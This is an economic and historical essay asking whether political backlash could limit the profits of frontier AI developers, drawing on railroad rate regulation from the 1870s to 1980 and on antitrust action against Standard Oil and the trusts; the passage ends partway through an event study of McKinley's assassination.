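# Whether political backlash limits how much value frontier AI developers can capture

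## Value creation, value capture and the ways politics limits returns

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Investors have financed them expecting very large profits. Owners of earlier dominant technologies had similar expectations, and several met a political backlash. Political backlash here means public hostility to a firm or technology that leads to laws, lawsuits, taxes, permit refusals or election results. American governments regulated the railroads' rates, broke up Standard Oil and later the Bell telephone monopoly, and have sued the largest internet companies. AI developers could face a similar backlash, though how much it would cost them is disputed.

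Investors care about the answer because the price they pay for a stake in a developer depends partly on how much profit they expect politicians to let them keep. Governments need to know how much they can take without deterring investment they want. The answer also matters to people who work on AI safety, because the profits a developer hopes to make affect how much risk it will take. A political limit on profits might therefore slow a race. But a developer that fears a backlash could respond with more careful testing or with more lobbying, and that choice matters a good deal to everyone else.

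### What owners keep of the value they create

The value a technology creates is the total gain to its users and suppliers. Suppose a customer would pay up to $50 for something that costs $5 to make and sells for $8. The sale creates $45 of value. The customer gets $42 of that, which economists call consumer surplus, and the seller gets $3. Value capture is the part the owners keep as profit, here $3. The capture share is value captured divided by value created, here about 7%.

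Innovators seem to keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that they captured only about 2–3% of the social gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), a follow-up with estimates for major industries, again found that innovators captured a tiny fraction. The 2–3% figure is an average over an entire economy, so a single firm that dominates its market could do far better. It also reflects the combined effects of competition and politics, which can't be separated using this figure alone.

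Early evidence on chatbots points the same way. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis, Eggers and colleagues (2026) ran online choice experiments to estimate how much American adults would need to be paid to give up tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median $11.40, so a minority of users who value the tools very highly account for most of the total. Multiplied over 115 million adult users and twelve months, the mean gives a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year. The researchers compared this with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide revenue from such tools. Even if all of that revenue were profit, suppliers would capture less than 8% of the combined total. The comparison is rough because the surplus covers only American users while the revenue is worldwide, and it leaves out what businesses gain when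 they build AI into their own work.

### Five instruments and three kinds of limit

Governments that want to reduce what owners keep have five main instruments:

- Price control: a regulator sets the most that a firm may charge, often so as to allow a "fair return", a percentage on invested capital that the regulator considers reasonable.
- Break-up: a court or legislature splits one company into several.
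- Compulsory sharing: the law obliges a firm to open its network, patents or data to rivals.
- Taxes or public stakes: the state takes part of the profit, either as a tax (a windfall tax, if legislators aim it at profits they regard as unusually high or unearned) or as a shareholder.
- Refusal of permits or inputs: an authority withholds something that the firm needs, such as building permission or a grid connection.

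The effect of these measures on an investment depends less on their legal form than on how they reduce returns. Price control at a fair return sets a hard ceiling, so above a certain level, extra success brings the owners nothing. A break-up or a new tax may never come, so investors discount for the expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by its size.

A refused permit often amounts to a delay. A bill in Maine likewise proposed to block new data centres above 20 megawatts only until late 2027. With a discount rate of 10% a year, a permanent stream of profits that starts two years late loses about 17% of its present value. If rivals will catch up in four years regardless, the same delay destroys about 55% of the value, because it uses up half of the firm's lead. Delay is therefore more serious for a firm with a short technical lead than for one with a secure monopoly. Refusals were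 still tolerable for the largest cloud companies in the spring of 2026, when blocked projects came to between 8% and 20% of a single year's capital spending, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

A political measure is a binding limit only if it leaves owners with less than they would have earned against the same rivals without political intervention. Capping a firm's earnings at 150 a year has no effect if competition already holds them to 100. The following example, with invented numbers, applies the same idea to an expected loss. A technology creates 1,000 of value a year, and its owners operate either in a competitive market or as a monopoly.

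| | Competitive market | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Value created | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Owners' profit before politics | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of a political reaction | 30% | 80% |
| Part of profit lost if it comes | 50% | 60% |
| Expected profit after politics | 85 | 260 |
| Expected cost of politics | 15 | 240 |

In the competitive market, rivals take 900 of the 1,000 and politics takes an expected 15, so an investor should worry almost entirely about rivals. For the monopolist, politics is the main threat, with an expected cost of 240, or 48% of profit. Part of this gap comes from assuming that a monopolist provokes a likelier and harsher reaction, which is plausible because its profits are larger and easier to see. But even with the same 30% chance of losing half its profit, the monopolist would lose an expected 75 a year, compared with 15 in the competitive market.

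The monopolist remains better off. Even an 80% chance of losing everything would leave it an expected 100, the same as the competitive firm earned before politics. A backlash on this scale makes dominance much less valuable but still worth aiming for, at least for owners who can bear the risk.

The table also holds the chance of a reaction fixed, but a firm's conduct may change it, which matters for safety. A limit is conditional if the firm's conduct triggers it, as when an accident leads to new law, and unconditional if it applies however the firm behaves. If careful conduct cut the monopolist's risk from 80% to 50%, its expected profit would rise from 260 to 350, so caution would be worth up to 90 a year to it. A tax imposed regardless of conduct would not give it this incentive to be careful.

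### Why a government's promise may not hold

The chance of a political reaction may also change after investors have committed their money. Suppose a plant costs 1,000 to build and 20 a year to run, and its investors want a 10% return. They will build it only if they expect revenue of at least 120 a year. Once it is built, they will keep it running as long as revenue exceeds 20. A government can therefore promise them 150 and later impose prices or taxes that leave them 40, and the plant will still run. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Investors who see it coming invest less, which hurts the government too, so a state that wants more investment later has some reason to keep its word.

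Raymond Vernon, who studied multinational companies, built a theory of foreign investment on this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the sequence. At first the company has more bargaining power, because it can invest elsewhere and has skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Then the company invests in mines or wells that it can't move, which gives the government leverage. Meanwhile local firms learn the business, and the government comes to see the original deal as a poor one, especially if profits are much higher than either side expected. It raises taxes, adds conditions or, at the extreme, expropriates the company.

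The nationalisations of the early 1970s fit this account well, though some owners still had leverage. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, an American company that had built alliances inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. The theory fits less well outside natural resources. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that bargains with manufacturers mostly did not obsolesce, particularly in high technology, where investments are smaller and more mobile and the know-how is harder to copy. Governments remain dependent on companies that keep supplying new technology. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained bargaining power as they built ties with local suppliers and distributors. Eden and colleagues conclude that governments and firms constantly renegotiate many policies, and that the obsolescing bargain is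 one special case.

AI developers have assets of both kinds. A data centre, like a copper mine, is hard to move. A trained model is easy to move, and a steady supply of better ones is the sort of thing that protected high-technology firms in Kobrin's study. Vernon's theory, however, concerns a foreign company facing a host government. An American developer facing Washington has no separate home government to argue on its behalf, and leaving the country would be far harder than moving a factory from one host to another. Kobrin's results therefore probably understate the risk a developer faces from its own government.

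### How far a regulator will push

Sunk capital explains why a government can worsen the terms, but not how far it will want to go. George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is a transfer of wealth that politicians sell to the highest bidder, whereas the standard view before the 1970s was that regulators correct market failures on behalf of the public. A small group with a lot at stake per head, typically the producers, will organise and pay for favourable rules, while millions of consumers with a few dollars each at stake won't find out what the rules are. An industry that dominates its regulator in this way has achieved regulatory capture, which is a separate concept from value capture.

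Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, generalised Stigler's theory and came to a less lopsided conclusion. In the model of Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, a regulator chooses a price $p$ so as to maximise a political majority $M(p, \pi)$. A higher price loses votes among consumers, and higher industry profit $\pi$ gains support from producers. Profit in turn depends on the price through a function $f$, which has the shape of a hill: it rises from zero at the competitive price to a peak at the monopoly price. The regulator does best where

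$$M_\pi \cdot f_p = -M_p,$$

in which subscripts stand for the effect of a small increase. The left side is the support gained from producers when the price goes up a little, and the right side is the support lost among consumers. As long as consumers punish higher prices at all, the right side is positive, so $f_p$ must be positive too. The price must then lie on the rising slope of the hill, below the monopoly peak.

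For example, suppose customers buy $100 - p$ units at price $p$, and each unit costs 20 to make. The competitive price is 20 and the monopoly price is 60, which yields a profit of 1,600. If the regulator cuts the price from 60 to 59, producers lose 1 and consumers gain about 40. A politician who cares at all about consumers' votes would make that cut. Raising the price from 20 to 21 is a nearly even trade, since producers gain 79 and consumers lose 79.5. Whether the regulator allows that rise depends on which group responds more strongly, and producers have an advantage because they are better organised. The price should therefore normally settle between the competitive and monopoly levels.

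Peltzman's reasoning also implies that politics can raise returns, which complicates the numerical example above. A regulator gains most by moving a price that starts near the competitive or the monopoly level, so fiercely competitive industries and monopolies both attract more regulation than industries with a handful of rivals and a price in between. In competitive industries, regulation protects existing firms by raising prices and keeping out newcomers. Peltzman also expected falling costs and growing demand to invite regulation, because they enlarge the surplus that a politician can hand out. He noted that new regulation had often reached fast-growing industries, such as electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century and airlines in the 1930s, but he offered this as a suggestive pattern that still needed a systematic test. If it holds, AI is an obvious candidate for regulation.

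Peltzman did not try to estimate where between the extremes the price will settle. His model also assumes that voters feel no envy or vindictiveness and care only about their own wealth, but those feelings are part of a backlash. A public that is angry at an industry, or frightened of it, might support measures that also cost consumers money, and the model neither predicts this nor rules it out.

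### Measuring what politics cost

Since theory allows political action to help or hurt owners, the effect has to come from data, and the usual tool is the event study. It measures how far a share price moved beyond its expected movement when news arrived. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes the procedure. The researcher picks an event and a short window around it, often the day of the announcement and the day after. From an earlier period, perhaps the 120 trading days before, the researcher estimates how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the difference between what happened and what this relation predicts:

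$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m),$$

where $R$ is the return on the share, $R_m$ the return on the whole market, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the estimated constants. Say a company's shares usually move 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, with $\alpha$ at zero. On the day a court rules against the company the market falls 1% and the shares fall 5%. The abnormal return is −3.8%, and for a company worth $500 billion that means investors took the ruling to cost its owners about $19 billion. The sign is informative too. As Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* explains, share prices should fall if a regulation protects consumers from market power and may rise if producers have turned it to their advantage.

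The method works only to the extent that the news surprises investors. Suppose a bill would cost a firm 10% of its value and investors already give it a 70% chance of passing. The share price already reflects 7 points of the loss, so it falls by only about 3% on the day the bill passes. Measuring that day alone would understate the cost by more than two thirds. *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder, 1985) tested the method on twenty major regulatory changes in the United States since 1887, taking announcement dates from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. The tests had "surprisingly little ability" to detect any effect, with monthly or daily data, because investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements. A study of merger rules tried to avoid this problem by looking for dates on which the probability of a change shifted. It also found mostly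 insignificant results, which, as MacKinlay points out, could mean either that the rules cost little or that the dates were the wrong ones.

An event study that finds no effect is thus weak evidence that a backlash was harmless. One that finds a large fall is better evidence of harm, but it measures what investors expected that day, and they may have been wrong. Studies of few firms also have little statistical power. MacKinlay calculates that a test on 50 companies detects a 1% abnormal return 94% of the time with daily data, but only 12% of the time with monthly data. There are far fewer than 50 frontier AI developers, and the privately held ones have no daily share price.

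Another approach is to look at owners' long-run returns, but a low return can have causes other than politics. Railroads, the classic case, had a century of rate regulation and long stretches of poor returns. But airlines and container shipping also created enormous value for others and little for their owners, and Capital Gains' *Capital-Intensity, Value Creation, and Value Capture* attributes this to competition. When anyone with money can buy the expensive equipment a business depends on, competitors open their own routes before the pioneer can establish a monopoly. Containers enriched East Asian manufacturers and American retailers, while shipowners faced rising capital costs and cyclical demand. The essay finds the same dynamic in AI, where researchers who leave a large laboratory can quickly raise money to compete with it. To blame politics for a low return, we therefore need some estimate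 of what the owners would have earned against the same rivals without government intervention, for instance from similar firms that escaped regulation, or from the same firms before and after it.

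## Railroads from the Granger laws to deregulation, 1870s–1980

Railroads come closer than most industries to offering that comparison. American owners ran them for decades with little interference, then worked under a federal regulator for most of a century, and economists have measured how railroad shares moved at several turning points. Regulation seems to have raised railroad profits a little in the 1880s, but it cut them sharply after 1910.

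### Farmers and the first rate laws

Railroads in the 1870s typically faced competition at the ends of their lines but not in between. Several companies carried freight between Chicago and New York and undercut one another's rates, while a farm town along the route usually had only one railroad and paid what it charged. The Wabash line, for instance, charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer.

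Midwestern farmers organised against such rates through the Grange, a society founded in 1867. Between 1871 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which set maximum rates or required a state commission to set them. Commissions in New York and New England could only hold hearings and publish findings. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, argues that this difference mattered little, because railroads thought it foolish to defy even an advisory commission.

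Ira Munn and George Scott, who owned a Chicago grain warehouse, challenged a similar Illinois law that capped the price of storing grain, arguing that it took their property without due process. The Supreme Court ruled against them 7–2 in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that owners who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it, and that anyone who thinks a legislature has abused this power should turn to the voters, not the courts. On the same day, the Court upheld Iowa's railroad rates.

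Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had all repealed or softened their Granger laws by 1878. Railroad building had slumped after the financial panic of 1873, the companies blamed the rate laws, and towns that still wanted a line pressed for terms more favorable to the railroads. One would expect this restraint in a hold-up problem, because a state can force down rates on existing track but can't make anyone build more.

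The Supreme Court also retreated from *Munn*. By *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), it had held that a rate was unconstitutional if it denied a railroad a fair return on the fair value of its property. Owners therefore had a floor under their returns as well as a possible ceiling, but both depended on the property's value, and there was no agreed way to measure it.

### Did the 1887 Act help the railroads?

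In *Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway v. Illinois* (1886), the case about Peoria and Gilman, the Supreme Court held that a state could not regulate the price of a journey that continued into other states. According to *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987), the ruling broke a ten-year deadlock in Congress between the House, where short-distance shippers dominated, and the Senate, where railroads did. The two chambers had a compromise bill within six weeks of the ruling.

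The Interstate Commerce Act became law in February 1887. It required "reasonable and just" rates, made railroads publish them, and outlawed rebates, which were secret discounts for favoured shippers. It also banned pooling, in which rival lines divided traffic or revenue among themselves. Its short-haul clause barred railroads from charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. The Act created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints, but gave it no power to set rates.

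Railroads had wanted some of this regulation. The lines between Chicago and the East Coast had formed a cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, which Walsh says operated openly and legally from 1880 to 1886. Members could take traffic from one another by offering secret rebates, and the cartel struggled to stop them because no court would punish the cheating. Albert Fink, who ran the cartel, told the Senate in 1879 that he favoured published rates and a ban on rebates. According to the Mises Institute history, he also wanted the law to enforce pools. Congress banned rebates, as he had asked, but it also outlawed pools.

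Gilligan and colleagues identified a less obvious benefit of the short-haul clause to railroads, which is that it discouraged them from undercutting each other on long routes. Suppose a railroad carries 100 tons over a long route and 100 tons over a short one, both at $7 a ton, and each extra ton costs $2 to carry. If it cuts the long rate to $6, it takes 40 tons from its rivals. Its long-haul revenue rises from $700 to $840 and its costs rise by $80, so it earns $60 more. Under the clause, however, it must also cut the short rate to $6, which loses it $100 on its existing short-haul traffic. The cut would therefore leave it $40 worse off, and the same is true for its rivals.

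The clause therefore pushed short-haul rates down from near the monopoly level and could push long-haul rates up from near the competitive level. Peltzman's model predicts roughly this outcome when a regulator wants support from both sides. A railroad benefited from the clause only if it gained more on long hauls than it lost on short ones.

To find out which effect was larger, Gilligan and colleagues used monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and one group of coal companies, which were large short-haul shippers. They measured abnormal returns in October and November 1886, around the *Wabash* ruling, and in April and May 1887, when the Commission began work and signalled that it would apply the clause strictly.

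| Group of shares | Abnormal return, both events together |
|---|---|
| Coal companies | 15.8% |
| Southern railroads | 13.1% |
| Joint Executive Committee railroads | 11.0% |
| Western railroads | 4.6% |
| Railroads with mostly short-haul traffic | 4.1% |
| Iowa railroads | 2.3% |

Only the three largest gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper's average gain for railroads is 6.12%, though a simple average of the five groups would be 7.0%. Its authors convert the 6.12% into about $461 million nationwide, using what they call a crude calculation.

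Prager's (1989) event study, *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, also found that the Act raised railroad share prices significantly. It found that the shares fell on news of the 1890s court decisions that stripped the Commission of much of its power. If the Commission had been holding down railroad profits, investors should have welcomed those decisions.

The two studies agree that railroad shares rose in 1887 but disagree about why. Prager sides with "revisionist" historians such as Gabriel Kolko, who argued in the 1960s that railroads welcomed regulation because it helped hold their cartels together. Gilligan and colleagues tested whether the groups with the shakiest cartels gained the most and found no such pattern. Railroads with high returns on capital, a sign of monopoly on short hauls, gained more, while those in regions with valuable farmland gained less,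 presumably because farmers there had more influence over state regulators.

Those comparisons rest on just five groups of railroads, which is thin evidence for choosing between theories. The published version, *The economic incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1990), also weakens the case that the short-haul clause was the main source of the railroads' gains, because it reports that the Commission's early rulings on the clause reversed some of those gains.

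The *Wabash* ruling made federal regulation more likely, but it also freed railroads from state control of interstate traffic, and relief about that may explain part of the rise in late 1886. It seems safe to conclude that investors did not expect the 1887 Act to hurt railroad owners and probably expected it to help some of them. The evidence is too weak to show how much they expected it to help, or through which provision.

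### What owners kept in 1890

Even with this help, railroad owners did not earn much on average. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, used census data to estimate how much manufacturing grew in each county when new track, often far away, gave it cheaper access to customers and suppliers. They then modelled the country without railroads and found that national productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7% lower, a loss of $3.2 billion a year. The railroads' own return was $285 million a year on capital of $8.1 billion. Adding this return and $414 million a year for higher farmland values to the $3.2 billion gives a social return of 48% a year.

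The private return was 3.5%. The $285 million is mainly $145 million in reported net income plus $217 million in interest paid to lenders, minus some losses and income from other sources. Owners and lenders kept 7% of the value the railroads created. The social return was about fourteen times the private return, although Hornbeck's (2025) lecture slides, *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, put the ratio at ten.

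The 48% depends heavily on an assumption about immigration. In the main estimate, fewer people immigrate to a country without railroads, so the population in 1890 is 66% smaller. If the population stays the same, productivity falls by only 5.5%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add the 2.7% that the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 for direct savings on transport, which makes 8.2%, or roughly $1 billion a year. The railroads' $285 million would then be a little over a fifth of the total. That share is much larger than 7%, but most of the value still goes to others.

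Political limits explain little of this, since in 1890 the Commission could not set rates. Overbuilding and price wars are better explanations. Companies borrowed heavily to lay competing lines through the same territory, then cut rates to fill trains they had to run anyway. Close to a quarter of the country's track went through bankruptcy and reorganisation between 1893 and 1897 (Schiffman 2001, *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929*). Shippers would apparently have paid much more if necessary. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, doubling every railroad's charges lowers productivity by 8.7%, only a third of the loss from having no railroads at all.

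### When the Commission gained real power

Two Supreme Court rulings in 1897 left the Commission with little power. One held that it could not set future rates. The other held that competition at the far end of a route could justify a higher charge for the shorter haul, which made the short-haul clause ineffective. Schiffman reports that the courts overturned the Commission in 90% of appealed rate cases from 1887 to 1897.

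Meanwhile the industry was becoming less competitive. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised the bankrupt lines and merged many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. The rate wars ended and dividends grew by 9.7% a year from 1900 to 1909. Competition no longer held profits down, so political limits could now reduce them.

The Hepburn Act (1906) let the Interstate Commerce Commission set maximum rates and gave railroads thirty days to comply. A railroad that appealed had to show both that its own rate was fair and that the Commission's was unfair. Railroads could rarely do so, because there were thousands of separate rates and no settled meaning of "just and reasonable". The Mann-Elkins Act (1910) let the Commission suspend any rate increase until it had held a hearing.

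These powers arrived just as prices began to rise quickly. Railroads asked repeatedly for higher rates, and the Commission mostly refused. Between 1910 and 1916 the general price level rose by 4.8% a year while average railroad rates fell by 0.34% a year. Dividends, which had been growing, shrank by 2.8% a year. By June 1916 railroads with 14.7% of the country's track were in receivership, the highest share since 1896.

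Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, studied share prices and found that several of the Interstate Commerce Commission's decisions from 1910 to 1917 caused statistically significant and economically meaningful losses for railroad shareholders. Kolko had cited the rise in average dividends, from 2.1% of the value of the stock in 1888 to 5% in 1910, as proof that regulation served the railroads. Schiffman objects that these figures stop just before the damage began.

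Schiffman also tried to measure the damage by estimating what railroads would have earned if the Commission had linked their rates to the cost of living from the start of 1911, assuming traffic stayed the same. He estimated that their net income from 1911 to 1915 would have totalled $3.48 billion, compared with the actual $2.30 billion.

His figure is probably too high. He predicts profit from revenue using the relationship between the two in 1890–1910, and in four of the five years the predicted extra profit is larger than the extra revenue it would come from. A more cautious estimate would count only the extra revenue, about $0.84 billion over the five years, and assume all of it would have become profit. On that estimate, the Commission's policy cost owners up to 27% of what they would otherwise have earned. That is still a large loss, and it excludes 1916, when prices rose fastest.

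In December 1917, with the railroads congested by war traffic, the federal government took over their operation, and Mullin found large gains in railroad shares. The government promised owners the average earnings of the three years to June 1917. Schiffman describes this as locking in low profits, and dividends did stay below their earlier average. But the alternative shareholders expected was soaring wages and fuel costs under a Commission that refused to raise rates. Operating costs rose from 71% to 86% of revenue during federal control, and under the guarantee the government bore that increase. The gain in share prices therefore supports Mullin's conclusion that the previous regime had been bad for owners.

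The findings of Prager and of Gilligan and colleagues for the 1880s are compatible with Mullin's for the 1910s, because the Commission's powers and the industry's circumstances changed in between. In 1887 the railroads' main problem was competition with each other. Published rates and a ban on rebates made it harder to undercut a rival in secret, and the Commission could not take away the resulting profit because it could not set maximum rates. By 1910 mergers had already ended the price wars, so railroads had little more to gain from such rules, and the Commission had acquired the power to hold rates down. Prices across the economy also fell for most of the twenty years before 1897, which made a frozen rate more valuable each year, but they rose afterward and eroded its value.

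Regulation based on profits also changed how railroads behaved. The historian Albro Martin, whose account Schiffman largely follows, argued that railroads learned they would not be rewarded for better technology or service, because a healthy profit gave the Commission a reason to refuse a rate increase and unions a reason to ask for higher wages. Schiffman suggests that this encouraged companies to borrow so that they could show large interest payments. Long-term debt rose from 51% of their combined debt and paid-in share capital in 1890 to 59% in 1929, though he also blames the bankruptcy process and state laws that barred insurers from buying shares. By 1938, after the Depression had cut revenue, bankrupt companies operated a third of all track.

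### The recapture clause

Congress returned the railroads to private operation on 1 March 1920 under the *Transportation Act, 1920*. For the first time, it told the Commission to set rates high enough to give the railroads a fair return. Congress set that return at 5.5% of the value of their property for 1920 and 1921, and the Commission added half a point for improvements. In exchange, the Act's recapture clause took part of any earnings above that return, which was the closest any measure in railroad history came to a literal cap on profit.

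The clause solved a pricing problem. Strong and weak railroads often served the same cities and had to charge the same rates, because shippers would otherwise all use the cheaper line and congest it. A rate that gave the weak line a 6% return might give the strong one 10%, while holding the strong line to 6% could bankrupt the weak one. Congress let both charge the higher rate, but half of the strong line's earnings above 6% went to the Commission, which lent the money to railroads that needed capital. The other half went into the strong line's own reserve, which it could use only for interest, rent or dividends in years when it earned less than 6%.

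Once the reserve reached 5% of the value of the property, the railroad could spend its half of any further excess as it liked. The clause therefore worked as a 50% levy on earnings above a threshold. A railroad that earned 10% a year paid out two points and put two into its reserve. After two and a half years the reserve was full, and the railroad could spend the remaining 8% freely.

A small Texas railroad challenged the clause in the Supreme Court in *Dayton-Goose Creek Railway Company v. United States* (1924), and nineteen other railroads, including the Union Pacific and the New York Central, filed briefs in its support. According to the Court's opinion, the company's earnings exceeded a 6% return on its property by $21,666.24 in the last ten months of 1920 and by $33,766.99 in 1921. It owed the Commission half of each sum, $10,833.12 and about $16,883. The Court noted that the company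 would still keep about 8%, which implies that it had earned about 10%.

The railroad argued that whatever it earned from rates the Commission had approved as reasonable was its private property, and that the government could not take half of it without compensation. A unanimous Court disagreed. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, who as president had signed the Mann-Elkins Act, wrote that a company in "a business dedicated to the public service" could not expect high or speculative dividends and had a right only to a fair return. He reasoned that the statute made the railroad a trustee for any excess, which "never becomes its property", so the government took nothing from it.

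Taft also answered the objection that any excess belonged to the shippers who had paid it. He wrote that the railroad could not make that claim on their behalf, and that the claim was wrong anyway because shippers had paid a reasonable price for a system that included the weaker lines they also needed. His argument depends on the premise from *Munn* that some businesses serve the public in a special sense. American law doesn't treat AI developers as common carriers, so supporters of a public stake in one could not simply reuse his argument.

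Owners had more success with the valuation of their property. A higher valuation raises a cap set as a percentage of value, and the Dayton-Goose Creek company argued that its property was worth more than the books showed, because value depends on the profit that an owner can expect. That reasoning is circular, since a railroad valued at whatever sum makes its profit a 6% return can never earn more than 6%. The Court avoided the question in 1924 because the company had reported the values itself and had never said what the true ones were.

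Other railroads raised the valuation issue properly. In *St. Louis & O'Fallon Railway v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court set aside a recapture order because the Commission had not given weight to the cost of building the railroad at current prices, which were far higher than before the war. Any valuation was now open to challenge, and collections largely stalled. The Depression then left almost no excess to recapture. Congress repealed the clause in 1933, made the repeal retroactive and returned the money already paid.

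The cap had hardly mattered for the industry as a whole. The Commission lowered the target return to 5.75% in 1922, and Schiffman shows that the railroads together did not reach it in any year of the 1920s. Trucks, buses and cars were taking their traffic, and higher rates would have driven away more of it. The clause affected only strong railroads in good years, while competition again limited the others more than the cap did.

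### Decline and the Staggers Act

Railroads' operating revenue barely grew during the 1920s. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the Commission as well, which protected railroads and established truckers from some price competition and kept freight rates higher than they might have been. The railroads still did not recover. They needed permission to change rates or abandon unprofitable lines, and as highways improved they lost their most profitable freight to trucks. The largest railroad, the Penn Central, went bankrupt in 1970.

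By then the track was wearing out. Accidents caused by track defects rose by nearly 400% between 1966 and 1976, and a quarter of the country's track had speed restrictions because it was dangerous, according to a Cato Institute paper (1988). Scribner (2013), in *Slow Train Coming*, blames a century of severe regulation for bringing the industry close to ruin. Both papers come from free-market organisations that argue against regulation. Trucks and government spending on highways would have hurt railroads under any rules. But rate control kept the companies from adjusting, and investors had little reason to put money into track when they could not expect a decent return.

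By 1976, when Congress began to loosen the rules, the Commission had held the power to cap rates for 70 years, and railroads had been losing traffic to trucks for most of that time. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 removed most of the rules. It let railroads set most of their own rates and sign confidential contracts with shippers, and the Commission kept control over rates only where a railroad faced no effective competition. Over the following decades, profits recovered and average freight rates fell after inflation, so the old rules had probably been costing both owners and customers money.

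## Standard Oil and the trusts, 1890–1914

Congress eventually let a commission set railroad rates, but it never let one set prices for oil refiners or cigarette makers, although some of them supplied more than four-fifths of the national market. Their owners instead faced the risk that a court would order a dominant company to split up. Presidents seldom sought such orders in the decade after 1890, but Theodore Roosevelt, who took office in 1901, sought them often. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil, the largest target, to dissolve.

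### How Standard Oil came to dominate refining

A trust was originally a legal device for running competing companies as one. The shareholders of each company handed their shares to a board of trustees and received certificates that entitled them to part of the combined profit. The companies remained legally separate, but the trustees decided prices and output for all of them. People soon used the word for any company that dominated its industry, whatever its legal form.

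John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil into kerosene, then the main lamp fuel. They adopted the trust form in 1882, and nine trustees came to control 84 companies, according to the ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911*. At its height in the late nineteenth century, Standard had as much as 90% of the country's refining capacity.

Economists still disagree about how Standard Oil became dominant, and Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, considers its success poorly understood. Critics at the time pointed to the secret rebates it obtained from railroads and accused it of selling below cost to ruin rivals. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, examined the charge of selling below cost and concluded that Standard had grown mainly by buying its rivals. Standard also kept cutting costs and built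 its own railroad tank cars and pipelines, which it could refuse to share. Customers don't seem to have suffered much at first. Bittlingmayer (1993), in *The Stock Market and Early Antitrust Enforcement*, cites a finding that the gap between the prices of refined and crude oil narrowed as the trust grew.

Congress passed the Sherman Act in July 1890, after years of agitation against the trusts. The Act banned agreements "in restraint of trade" and made it illegal to monopolise an industry. In *E. C. Knight* (1895), which concerned a company that controlled 98% of sugar refining, the Supreme Court held that manufacturing was not interstate commerce, so the Act did not cover mergers of manufacturers. In 1897 and 1898 it held that railroad cartels were illegal. Competitors therefore could not legally agree on prices, but it appeared that they could merge into one company and set a single price.

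More than 2,600 firms disappeared into mergers between 1898 and 1902, according to *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy* (Baker, Frydman and Hilt, 2020). The new companies had a combined capital of over $6 billion, when the country's annual output was below $20 billion. President William McKinley's attorneys general said that the *Knight* decision constrained them, and they brought only three antitrust suits, none against a manufacturer.

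State governments were no more successful against Standard. When an Ohio court ordered it to dissolve, the trust sold 64 of its companies to 20 others that it kept. It later regrouped under Standard Oil of New Jersey, because an 1889 New Jersey law let one company own shares in others.

### McKinley's assassination as an experiment

Investors usually see elections and new antitrust laws coming, so it is hard to measure how much these events cost owners. They had no warning when an anarchist shot President McKinley on the afternoon of Friday 6 September 1901.

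McKinley's vice president was Theodore Roosevelt, who as governor of New York had taxed corporate franchises and attacked abuses by large companies. New York's Republican leaders had put him on the national ticket partly to get him out of the state. If McKinley died, a president who disliked the trusts would replace one who had left them alone, while Congress, the courts and the attorney general stayed the same. McKinley lived for eight days after he was shot, and the news about his condition reversed twice.

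Baker and colleagues collected daily prices for companies on the New York Stock Exchange. They had enough data on 48 companies, 28 railroads and 20 industrial firms, to estimate how each share had normally moved with the market over the previous 75 trading days. Half of the 48 had recently taken part in mergers, which made them the most likely targets if Roosevelt enforced the Sherman Act.

| Trading day, September 1901 | News | Average change in share prices | Recently merged firms compared with the others |
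|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 7 | McKinley shot | −6.2% | −1.75 points |
| Monday 9 | Doctors expect him to recover | +3.3% | +1.97 points |
| Friday 13 | McKinley close to death | −5.1% | −1.41 points |
| Monday 16 | Roosevelt promises to continue McKinley's policies | +4.9% | +1.97 points |

The 6.2% fall was nearly four times the 1.6% average for six other shootings of presidents. Some of it may have been alarm at anarchist violence. But the average share fell by 5.1% on 13 September, when investors had known about the shooting for a week and the only fresh news was that Roosevelt would probably become president.

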